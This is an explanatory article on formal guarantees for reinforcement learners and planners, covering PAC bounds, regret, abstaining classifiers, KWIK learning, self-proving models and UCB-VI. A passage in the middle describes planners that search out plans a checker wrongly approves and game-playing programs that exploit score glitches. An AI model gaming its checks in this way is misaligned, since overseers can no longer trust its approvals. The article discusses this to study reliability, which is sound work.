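# Formal guarantees for reinforcement learners, planners and other learned decision systems

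## What a guarantee is, and what changes when a learner acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions, observing what follows and receiving numerical rewards. Over many attempts, it finds out which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and conversational agents. Planners are related programs that compute a course of action from a model of their environment, and that model often comes from data too.

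Many of these systems are large neural networks that nobody can check by reading them, and testing shows only how they behave in the situations tested. So researchers also try to prove that they have certain properties. A formal guarantee is a theorem that a system has some property whenever a list of assumptions holds. The property may concern how much reward the system earns, how fast it learns or which accidents it avoids. Much of the theory grew out of a guarantee for supervised learning, an easier problem in which the learner only has to label inputs.

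### A guarantee for a learner that only predicts

Suppose a program must learn to sort photographs of parcels into damaged and undamaged. It receives n photographs with their correct labels, and the photographs are drawn independently from one probability distribution that it does not know. It also has a finite list H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which labels every photograph correctly. It picks any rule that fits all n examples. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh photograph from the same distribution.

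No learner can be sure of finding the perfect rule this way. All n photographs might happen to show undamaged parcels, and even a good sample will miss some rare kinds of damage. A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", leaves room for both problems: with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the best. Here δ limits the chance of a misleading sample, and ε limits the error that remains after a decent one. Since the best rule on the list makes no errors, the learner's rule must have error at most ε. The following number of examples is enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses:

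n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To prove the bound, call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A given bad rule labels one random photograph correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

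Suppose the list holds 2²⁰ rules, about a million, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 6.91. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 2,080 examples, regardless of how many photographs are possible. Doubling the list or halving δ adds only about 69 examples, but halving ε doubles the total.

This guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. If no rule on the list is perfect, the learner can still do nearly as well as the best one, but it needs more training examples. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² are then enough, or about 429,000 in the same case. If the warehouse installs a new camera after training, the photographs no longer come from the old distribution and the theorem does not apply.

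The idea goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant asked which logical formulas a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. Valiant allowed any distribution of examples and required the error and the failure probability each to stay below 1/h, for a single number h. Valiant illustrated this with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds ten types of marble, in any proportions, Valiant's bound implies that about 2,900 random draws are enough to be 99% sure that the types seen account for at least 99% of the marbles.

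### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Suppose the program now controls a robot that delivers parcels on one floor of an office building. The robot's makers have divided the floor into 40 squares. The robot starts each delivery at the depot and has 20 steps to reach the right office by one of two routes. The short route runs along a wet floor beside a stairwell, and one time in ten the robot slips and falls down the stairs. The long route is dry, but a door on the way is sometimes locked, and the robot gets through 98% of the time.

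The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these ingredients:

- States. Here a state is the robot's square together with whether it still has the parcel, which makes 80 states, plus one for lying at the bottom of the stairs.
- Actions. The robot can move north, south, east or west.
- Transition probabilities. For each state and action, these give the chance of each possible next state. They depend on the current state and action only, and earlier history makes no difference (this is the "Markov" part).
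- Rewards. The robot earns 1 on the step when it hands over the parcel and 0 on every other step.
- A horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. Here an episode is one delivery and H = 20.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the average total reward over an episode, V^π = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], where π is the policy and r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step. Since a delivery is worth 1, the value of a policy for this robot is the probability that the parcel arrives, which is 0.90 for the short route and 0.98 for the long one. If the makers knew every transition probability, they could compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step, but they don't, so a good policy has to be learned.

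There are two common ways to score a learner here. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the direct counterpart of the supervised definition: with probability at least 1 − δ, after a stated number of episodes, the learner outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the optimal value. This does not measure how well the learner performs during those episodes. The second score, regret, is the reward lost while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Suppose the robot takes the short route for its first 250 deliveries and the long route for the next 750. It loses an average of 0.08 of a parcel on each early delivery, so its expected regret over the thousand is 20 parcels.

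### Four things that change

Sorting photographs is a Markov decision process with a horizon of one. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the photograph is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 if the label is right. Difficulties arise when the horizon is longer than one.

A learner's actions affect its future inputs. A program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whatever label it gave the last one, but the squares a robot visits depend on where it decided to go. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the environment no longer provides a training set, and that the learner may not know which distribution of states its policy will face. A policy that picks whatever looks best may head for states where its estimates are wrong, because the errors make those states look good. If the robot overrates the wet corridor,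 it will keep using it. A small average error on old data is therefore weak evidence that a new policy will perform well.

A learner that acts also sees only the results of the actions it tried. One labelled photograph tests all million rules on the list at once, including rules the learner would never have picked, which is why 2,080 examples can be enough for a million rules. One run of a robot shows only what followed the turns it took. If the robot turns left or right at random at 20 forks in a row, the chance that any given fixed policy would have made the same 20 turns is one in 2²⁰, so the run almost never shows directly what that policy would have earned.

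Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the forks form a tree ending in 2²⁰ doors, with the reward behind one of them and one policy leading to each door. This list of policies is as long as the list of photograph rules, but the learner can find out what is behind a door only by opening it. It must therefore open about half of them, more than 500,000, to have an even chance of finding the reward. This holds even if the learner can start from any fork and only needs to get within 0.5 of the best value. In general, the number of trials grows like A^H, where A is the number of actions. Better bounds need further assumptions, such as a small number of states.

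The learner finds out about an action only by trying it, so it gives up reward to get information. Kakade notes that there is no sharp line between training and test phases, because time the learner spends improving its policy is often time it does not spend using the policy.

A third change is that the chance of failure grows with the length of the run. Suppose the robot picks a wrong action in 1% of steps, independently, and any wrong action loses the parcel. It would deliver 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its parcels over runs of 20 steps, but only about 13% over runs of 200. Real errors are rarely independent, because one wrong action can put the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where another is more likely. This problem comes up again with learners that imitate recorded behaviour. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make a related point about safety in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement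 Learning Policies*: a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still cause an accident through small deviations that add up over a long run.

Errors in estimated values grow in a similar way. Some versions of the theory have no fixed horizon. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within e of the true value, the policy that follows those estimates loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 in the estimates allows a loss of up to 0.4. The cause of a failure is also harder to find, since a parcel that fails to arrive by step 20 may have been lost because of a wrong turn at step 3.

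The fourth change is that some errors are permanent. Mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next, but a delivery robot that falls down the stairs can deliver nothing more until somebody carries it back up. Theory that works in episodes assumes this kind of rescue, since each episode begins again at the start state. Kakade treats the case without resets, where experience is one unbroken chain, as the most challenging setting. There the stairwell may be a trap, a state from which good performance can never be regained, and a robot that learns about stairs by trying them discovers the trap only after it can no longer recover.

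### Carrying the definition over

In 2003 researchers still had no agreed formal definition of how much experience a reinforcement learner needs. Fiechter had shown in 1994 that a learner could succeed with a feasible amount of experience if it had an action that returned it to a fixed start, and later algorithms did not need such an action. Kakade proposed counting the steps at which the learner's current policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) built a unified treatment on this count in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. They call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the count stays below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

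Valiant's learner makes its mistakes during training and then delivers a good rule, whereas a PAC-MDP learner never formally finishes training. Strehl and colleagues say that they place no limit on when the bad steps occur or how bad they are, so a few may come after years of good service. The definition also compares the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. A robot that has fallen to the bottom of the stairs, with nobody to help, therefore counts as optimal, because even the best policy would earn nothing from there.

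### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

Steier sorts guarantees for reinforcement learning by how the data is obtained, how complex the environment is and what the learner must deliver. This works well for comparing how much data different methods need. Classifying guarantees about safety rules, runtime monitors and already trained controllers requires a somewhat wider set of questions.

1. What property does it guarantee? High value, low regret and never entering the stairwell are three different properties. With ε = 0.1 the short route passes as near-optimal, since 0.90 is within 0.1 of 0.98, although it sends one robot in ten down the stairs. The reward in this example counts parcels, and a guarantee about reward protects nothing that the reward leaves out.

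2. For which environments does it hold? The bounds of Strehl and colleagues hold for every MDP with a given number of states and actions, including the nastiest, and the authors accept that they can be too conservative for the ones met in practice. A proof about one floor plan can be much sharper, but it may fail when somebody moves a cupboard.

3. With probability over what? In a PAC guarantee, δ refers to luck during learning: which examples turned up, or how the robot happened to slip. If a thousand firms each trained a robot with δ = 0.001, on average at most one would get a policy outside the tolerance, and the theorem gives that firm no way to notice. The value of a policy is already an average over luck in later runs, so a policy with value 0.97 still loses 3% of its parcels. Neither figure is a predictive value, the probability that an answer is right given that the system gave it.

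4. Under which assumptions does it hold, and can anyone check them? Independent examples, a true rule on the list and resets after each episode are all assumptions. Some are uncheckable even in principle. Steier notes that a common measure of data coverage, meaning how well recorded data include the situations a new policy would meet, depends on the optimal policy. Nobody knows that policy beforehand, so practitioners have to estimate the measure through substitutes.

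5. Is it about the learning method or the finished policy? PAC bounds concern a method, and they apply again when the firm moves the robot to another building and retrains it. The techniques that Marzari and colleagues survey start from a policy after training and look for a proof that it satisfies a stated requirement, or for a case where it breaks it. How the policy came about makes no difference to such a proof. But the proof covers that policy only, and after any retraining somebody has to do the work again.

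## What it means for a system's answers to be usually right

Suppose a firm promises that its system's typical answers have high predictive value, which is the figure a user wants when deciding whether to rely on an answer. Nobody could prove or refute the promise as stated, because "typical" has no exact meaning.

A firm that gives a PAC guarantee promises that in at least a 1 − δ share of training runs, the trained system will give wrong answers on at most an ε share of inputs. Both shares depend on a probability distribution, so the firm has to state which inputs it means, in what proportions they occur, and how it drew its training examples from them.

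This still isn't a statement about predictive value, because a system need not answer every input. If it answers a share c of them, then

predictive value ≥ 1 − ε/c

A system that always answers has c = 1, so its predictive value equals its accuracy. For a system that answers only 2% of inputs, ε = 0.01 guarantees a predictive value of just 50%.

Predictive value is also an average over inputs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that doesn't settle whether 42 is right. Suppose nine-tenths of the benchmark is equations and the rest is word problems, and the model solves every equation but fails every word problem. It scores 90%, yet any student who asks it a word problem gets a wrong answer.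 A guarantee about a particular input would have to hold for each question separately.

### How an accurate checker approves bad plans

Suppose a planner proposes delivery plans and a checker approves or rejects them. One plan in a hundred is good, and the checker is right 99% of the time on both good and bad plans. Out of 10,000 plans, it approves 99 of the 100 good ones and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only half of the plans it approves are good.

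In general, if p is the share of good plans, t the chance that the checker approves a good plan and f the chance that it approves a bad one, then

predictive value = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When a disease is rare, most positive test results can be false even if the test is good. Plan checkers have the same problem. If only one plan in 10,000 were good, and a checker judged 99% of good plans and 99% of bad plans correctly, only about 1% of the plans it approved would be good. Accuracy can hide this problem, because when 1% of plans are good, a checker that rejects every plan is also 99% accurate.

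The 50% figure assumes that the checker receives random plans, but a planner that searches for approved plans doesn't choose them at random. Suppose the checker's map wrongly shows a goods lift as always working, and this error causes all 99 wrong approvals. Plans that use the lift look quick on that map. If the planner collects the 198 approved plans and picks the one that looks quickest, it will probably pick a bad one. The checker's error rate on random plans hasn't changed, but the planner tends to select plans that the checker wrongly approves.

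*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in programs that learn video games from the score. A program that finds a glitch that gives very high scores exploits it and ignores the rest of the game. The paper points out that more capable systems are better at finding loopholes in tests, so improving the planner can make an approval less predictive.

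A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long plan, as it did over the delivery robot's long runs. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, only about 37% of 100-step runs are free of errors. If the errors are not independent, that share could be anything from 0 (every run contains exactly one error) to 99% (one run in a hundred has an error at every step and the rest have none). With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, at least 99% of 100-step runs are free of errors, whether or not the errors are independent.

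### "Quite doable"

Taylor and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. In July 2015, MIRI's approach led to an argument about PAC guarantees in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, a post by So8res on the forum LessWrong. The post called for unusually high confidence in a superintelligent system's safety before anyone tests it online. The commenter jacob_cannell preferred to test safety by experiment, on weaker systems first. Another commenter, now listed only as "anonymous", thought that formal verification of learning systems with PAC-style bounds "should be quite doable", reasoning that PAC learning was already the foundation of machine learning.

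A third reader, YVLIAZ, objected that the PAC model covers only supervised learning and ignores the temporal side of learning. The reader added that some simple things, such as finite automata, are not PAC-learnable even though people seem to learn them easily. The anonymous commenter agreed that bounds for more complicated settings were an open research problem, but wanted to see an impossibility theorem before calling such bounds impossible.

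YVLIAZ was right about Valiant's original definition, but by 2015 Kakade, and later Strehl and colleagues, had extended it to learners that act over time. Even with those results, the commenter's "quite doable" was too optimistic for the systems under discussion, though it suited small decision problems better. The bounds grow with the number of states, and a general-purpose AI would face far too many states for them to be useful.

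A PAC guarantee means that, with probability 1 − δ, the system errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The anonymous commenter gave this fraction as 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.01 would allow errors on 99% of inputs instead of 1%. The guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution, and a planner's search may lead well outside it.

### Answering only when the surviving rules agree

A system can raise its predictive value by abstaining when it is unsure. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, describe a learner that produces a program that can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if the program's "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. A program that always replies "I don't know" would meet this condition, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it replies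 "I don't know" on at most an ε share of inputs. The ε that limits errors in a PAC guarantee therefore limits abstentions here.

The method starts with a list of candidate rules, keeps those that fit all the examples so far, and answers only when the remaining rules agree. If the true rule is on the original list and the labels are correct, it is never removed, so every answer the method gives matches it.

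A complicated concept would need an impossibly long list of candidate rules, so Rivest and Sloan have a teacher break it into small lessons, each with a manageable number of candidates. Their example, a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, takes seven lessons, one of which is "my child or my parent". In later lessons, the learner uses an example only if, for each earlier lesson, all the surviving candidates agree on it, so an early confusion cannot spread. The finished program might output "I don't know" for an orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter, but it would not misclassify her.

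El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how often a system must abstain to be this reliable. Selective classification is their term for classification with an option to abstain. They score a system by its answer rate (which they call coverage) and its risk, the average loss on the inputs it answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, predictive value is 1 minus the risk. They prove that, among learners that must never err, none can have a higher answer rate than one that answers exactly when all surviving rules agree.

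The cost is in examples. A list of |H| rules has at most 2^|H| possible sets of survivors. Take a set that includes the true rule and whose members disagree on more than an ε share of inputs. They can all survive only if none of the n examples falls in that share, which has probability at most e^(−εn). Adding this up over all the sets gives a sufficient number of examples:

n ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

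The PAC bound for the parcel photographs contained ln|H|, and this one contains |H| itself. For the same million rules, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the number of examples required rises from about 2,080 to about 73 million. Each surviving rule may be wrong on only a small fraction of the photographs, but if a million rules are wrong on different photographs, their errors together can cover most of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some lists of rules and some distributions, no method can do much better.

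With infinitely many rules, the answer rate can drop to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear classifiers, which separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line or flat surface. Under one unfavourable distribution, a learner that must never err has to abstain on every input. They also prove that if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the answer rate approaches 100% as examples accumulate. Checking for agreement is easy with linear classifiers. The program adds the new input to its examples as a "yes", then as a "no", and abstains if a flat boundary can fit both versions.

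Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of examples, so developers usually compute an uncertainty score for each input instead. The system answers only if the score is below a threshold, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers in 2017. They used the network's highest output probability as its confidence and guaranteed a chosen error level with high probability, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states the goal as a condition on predictive value, requiring that the probability of an error, given that the system answered, be at most α.

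A developer can easily choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the developer keeps a running total over some labelled test answers, adding 1 − α for each accepted wrong answer and subtracting α for each accepted right one. The total is at or below zero exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most α. The total goes up and down as the threshold rises, so a developer who takes the highest threshold with a total at or below zero may have picked a point where the total dipped to that level only by chance. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact case in which an earlier method with this kind of rule misses its target.

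Wang and colleagues' method starts from a threshold certified as safe on separate data, then raises it past a limited number of further test answers. On three question-answering benchmarks, language models answered more questions with this method than with the safe threshold alone, though the method was cautious when the safety margin was small. Wang and colleagues state that their error rate is an average over test samples as well as future questions, so a firm with an unlucky sample may end up with a threshold whose error rate is above α.

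### KWIK learning

Rivest and Sloan's program is reliable on any input, but it is useful only while inputs come from the training distribution. A learner that acts changes its own inputs, so it may reach situations where its program gives no answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed the KWIK framework for this case in *Knows What It Knows*.

In KWIK learning, an adversary may choose every input. The learner must either give a prediction within ε of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it sees the outcome. Here ε is the permitted error of a single prediction, no longer a share of inputs. A run fails if even one prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the run.

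Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a traveller who repeatedly crosses a small network of roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The traveller tries the middle route, which costs 13, and guesses weights that fit. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for the top route, so the traveller keeps to the middle one forever, even though the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that the top route includes a road whose cost can't be determined from what it has seen so far. It would provisionally treat that road as free, try it, and find the best route on the next trip. With three features, such a learner takes a worse route at most three times.

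When the list of rules H is finite and outcomes are noiseless, the learner again answers only if the surviving rules agree. Whenever they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the outcome and strikes off at least one rule, so it can say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. In Li and colleagues' example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

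Noise increases the number of examples a learner needs. A KWIK learner needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, or about 38,000 tosses for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Some rules are hard to learn even without noise. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when every condition in some unknown subset of n conditions holds. A learner that can guess "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never err might have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2), because it cannot tell from a "no" which condition failed.

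Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," and they take KWIK as a precedent. They accept that this looks extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, but argue that one small mistake in a safety-critical system can be a catastrophe. For the same reason, they consider a 95% success rate from conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of plausible answers, insufficient. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an undated online encyclopedia article, makes the same argument against PAC bounds.

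KWIK doesn't fully meet the demand. It limits how many times the learner outputs "I don't know" but not when, so it can't guarantee that the questions will stop by any given date. Somebody must also supply the answers, as with the learners discussed later that ask a mentor. KWIK's biggest weakness is that it assumes a correct rule is on the list. If none is, all the surviving rules can give the same wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite lists and linear rules with few variables. One extension doesn't need a correct rule on the list in some cases, but even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers have had more success with the same principle in planning, where safe action-model learning permits only actions that the recorded data show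 to be safe.

### Answers that carry a proof

All these methods depend on what the learner has seen. Amit and colleagues instead make the system prove each answer to a verifier, a short program that people write by hand and can analyse. The verifier may ask the system several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

- Completeness: for every input, some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer.
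- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above a small number s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

A model is β-self-proving if, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, it convinces the verifier that its answer is correct with probability at least β. Soundness means that on any given input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model must therefore be correct on at least a β − s share of inputs. β bounds an average over inputs, which is how often the user gets an accepted answer. An unlucky training run can make accepted answers rare, but it cannot raise s.

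Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a model supplies −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides that sum, so none can exceed 6. A false answer therefore never passes, so s = 0.

In one experiment, small language models were trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary model gave the right answer 99.8% of the time, but without proof. A model that learned from examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer for only 60.3% of pairs. Further training, with a reward whenever the verifier accepted a proof, raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. A model shown the intermediate steps of the calculation proved the most answers, 96.0%, and was right on 98.6% of pairs. A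 user who accepted only that model's proved answers would get no answer for 4% of pairs and would never get a wrong one.

When s is above zero, the chance that an approved candidate is good again depends on the share of candidates that are good. In the earlier example, 1% of the planner's plans are good. If the checker still approves 99% of good plans but now accepts only one bad plan in a million, then out of 100 million plans it approves 990,000 good ones and 99 bad ones, so about one approved plan in 10,000 is bad. But if only one plan in a million were good, about half the approved plans would again be bad.

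If "one in a million" is an average over bad plans, the checker may accept the same few bad plans every time, and a planner can search for them. Soundness is stronger, because it means every bad plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted on each attempt. A planner that makes a million independent attempts could still get a bad plan accepted with a probability of up to 63%. To reduce this risk, the checker's owner can limit the number of attempts, or run the check twice with fresh randomness and require both runs to pass, which lowers the maximum chance per attempt to one in a trillion.

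Amit and colleagues report that developers have since widely adopted training with rewards from a verifier, under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". Users of a model trained this way get a guarantee only if the verifier is sound and somebody runs it on the answer they receive, as when a model writes mathematical proofs for a checker such as Lean. Amit and colleagues' method needs a separately trained model for each task, and for many everyday requests nobody knows how to write a verifier.

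Later work relaxes the requirement for a handwritten verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day study learned verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier performs every check exactly. If the reviewer lets through one bad plan in a hundred, half the approved plans are bad, as in the original calculation.

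## Learning a good policy by trial and error

A learner that always picks the option it currently estimates to be best can get stuck with a worse one. Suppose the delivery robot tries each of its routes once. The short route works, but the door on the long route is locked that time. The robot now estimates the long route's success rate at 0 and never tries it again.

Most algorithms with good guarantees avoid this through optimism. They score each action by the highest value consistent with the data so far. One locked door is weak evidence, so the long route keeps a high score until the robot has tried it often enough to rule that score out.

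### UCB-VI, step by step

The standard example is UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It needs a finite number of states S and actions A, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and episodes of a known length H. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a version that works as follows:

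1. Count. For every state, action and step of the episode, the algorithm records how many times it has taken the action there (n) and where the action led. If 8 of 10 moves north from some square succeeded, it estimates the probability of success at 0.8.
2. Add a bonus. Each action gets extra value for uncertainty. In the simplest form this is H/√n, times a constant and a logarithm, so four times as many trials halve the bonus.
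3. Plan. Working backwards from the last step h = H, the algorithm computes an optimistic value for each action a in each state s:

   Q_h(s,a) = min{H, r_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s,a)}

Here r is the reward, P̂ the estimated transition probability, b the bonus, and V_{h+1}(s′) the highest optimistic value of any action in the next state s′. After the last step, V is zero. An action the algorithm has never tried gets the maximum Q, which is H.
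4. Act. For one episode, the algorithm takes the action with the highest Q in each state it reaches.
5. Repeat with the new counts.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the method as optimism combined with dynamic programming, the standard name for the backward calculation in step 3. Without the bonus, the algorithm would plan as if its estimates were exact. This approach is called certainty equivalence, and it suits other ways of collecting data.

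### Why optimism limits regret

The proof first shows that, with high probability, every optimistic value is at least as high as the true optimal value. The inequality holds after the last step, where both values are zero. If it holds at step h + 1, it also holds at step h, because the bonus at step h is large enough to cover the error in the estimated transition probabilities.

The regret of an episode is the optimal value minus the value of the policy the algorithm ran. Since the optimistic value is at least the optimal value, the regret is at most the optimistic value minus the policy's true value. These are the predicted and true values of the same policy, and they differ mainly by the bonuses collected along the algorithm's path. So if the policy performs much worse than predicted, the algorithm must have passed through states and actions with large bonuses, and those bonuses are now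 smaller.

The last step is to add up the bonuses. Over K episodes the algorithm makes KH visits, spread over SAH combinations of state, action and step. For a combination visited N times, the sum of 1/√n from n = 1 to N is at most 2√N. The total of these bounds over all combinations is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2√(SAH × KH), or 2H√(SAK). Each bonus also has a factor of H, so the regret is on the order of √(H⁴SAK).

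Azar and colleagues reduced the regret by a factor of √H by using a bonus based on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of the worst case H². The variances along a path add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. Bounding each step's variance separately by H² would give a sum of H³. The regret falls to the order of √(H³SAK), or to H√(SAK) if the transition probabilities are the same at every step, as Azar and colleagues assumed, because the algorithm can then pool its counts across steps.

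### How many episodes a small problem needs

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a family of hard environments. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree to one of many leaves and takes an action there, which leads to a good state with probability ½ and otherwise to a bad state with no reward. One combination of time, leaf and action, unknown to the learner, has a slightly higher chance of leading to the good state. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, starting at a fixed step late enough that the learner loses no reward by waiting.

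There are about HSA combinations. The good state pays on the order of H in total, so a combination that is better by ε in value raises the probability by only about ε/H. Telling a fair coin from one with that much bias takes on the order of H²/ε² tosses. Testing every combination therefore takes on the order of

SAH³/ε²

episodes, times ln(1/δ). The same environments force a regret of at least the order of √(H³SAK) in K episodes. If transitions cannot change from step to step, there is no secret moment, and H² replaces H³ in both formulas.

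For S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, a horizon of H = 20 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the formula gives 100 × 10 × 8,000 = 8 million episodes, or 160 million steps. This tolerance is not strict, since the total reward in an episode can reach 20. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the requirement to 800 million episodes.

UCB-VI's own guarantee is weaker than this. Its regret bound has a second term, S²AH³, which raises the number of episodes required by S²AH³/ε. In the example, this adds 800 million episodes, for a total of 808 million. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the second term by modifying a related optimistic algorithm called MVP. Their regret bound matches the lower bound for every number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

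The logarithmic factors can be large, however. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has a factor of log⁵(SAHK/δ) under the square root, which multiplies the number of episodes needed. With δ = 0.001 and 8 million episodes, that factor is about 37 million. Constants also add to the bounds. In the simplest version of UCB-VI, the bonus is 7HL/√n with L = ln(5SAHK/δ). For the same numbers L is about 34, so an action's estimated value stays at the maximum until the algorithm has tried it about 58,000 times in the same state. Much of this probably reflects slack in the proofs. The formulas are more useful for showing how the difficulty grows than for predicting how long a particular robot will take to learn.

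The growth rates do separate good methods of exploration from bad ones. A common method, ε-greedy, follows the current estimates but sometimes takes a random action. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) describe a "combination lock" on which it fails. In each of the first H/2 steps, only one action keeps the learner on the path to the reward, and any other action puts the reward out of reach for that episode. If its estimates all start at zero, the learner learns nothing until it happens to choose every correct action in a single episode. With 10 actions and H = 20, this takes on the order of 10¹⁰ episodes. Jin and colleagues added an optimistic bonus to Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions without storing a model of the environment. With the bonus, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes and has no term exponential in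 H.

### Converting between regret and PAC

A learner with low regret can produce a single good policy by running for K episodes and then picking one of its K policies uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy from the optimal value is the average regret per episode. Jin and colleagues note that, by Markov's inequality, the shortfall is at most three times this average with probability at least 2/3.

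Higher confidence requires many more episodes this way. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition that the average regret must fall below εδ. Since average regret shrinks like 1/√K, dividing δ by 10 multiplies the number of episodes by 100, whereas the lower bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ). The same paper warns that the conversion can fail for regret bounds tailored to one environment.

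A learner can explore until it has an ε-optimal policy and then use that policy for the rest of the run. Exploration takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, and each later episode loses up to ε. With the best choice of ε, regret over K episodes grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The PAC-MDP definition, which counts every episode more than ε worse than optimal over an unlimited run, is harder to reconcile with regret. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that a learner with an optimal regret bound may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough. A learner with a PAC bound may stop improving once it is within ε of optimal, and so lose ε/2 in every episode forever. The paper gives the example of medical treatment, where a regret bound does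 not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

Uniform-PAC is a stronger standard than a PAC bound for a single ε. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ) for every ε > 0 simultaneously. A learner that meets this standard converges to an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. It also has a PAC bound for every ε and, if the polynomial grows no faster than 1/ε², regret on the order of √K.

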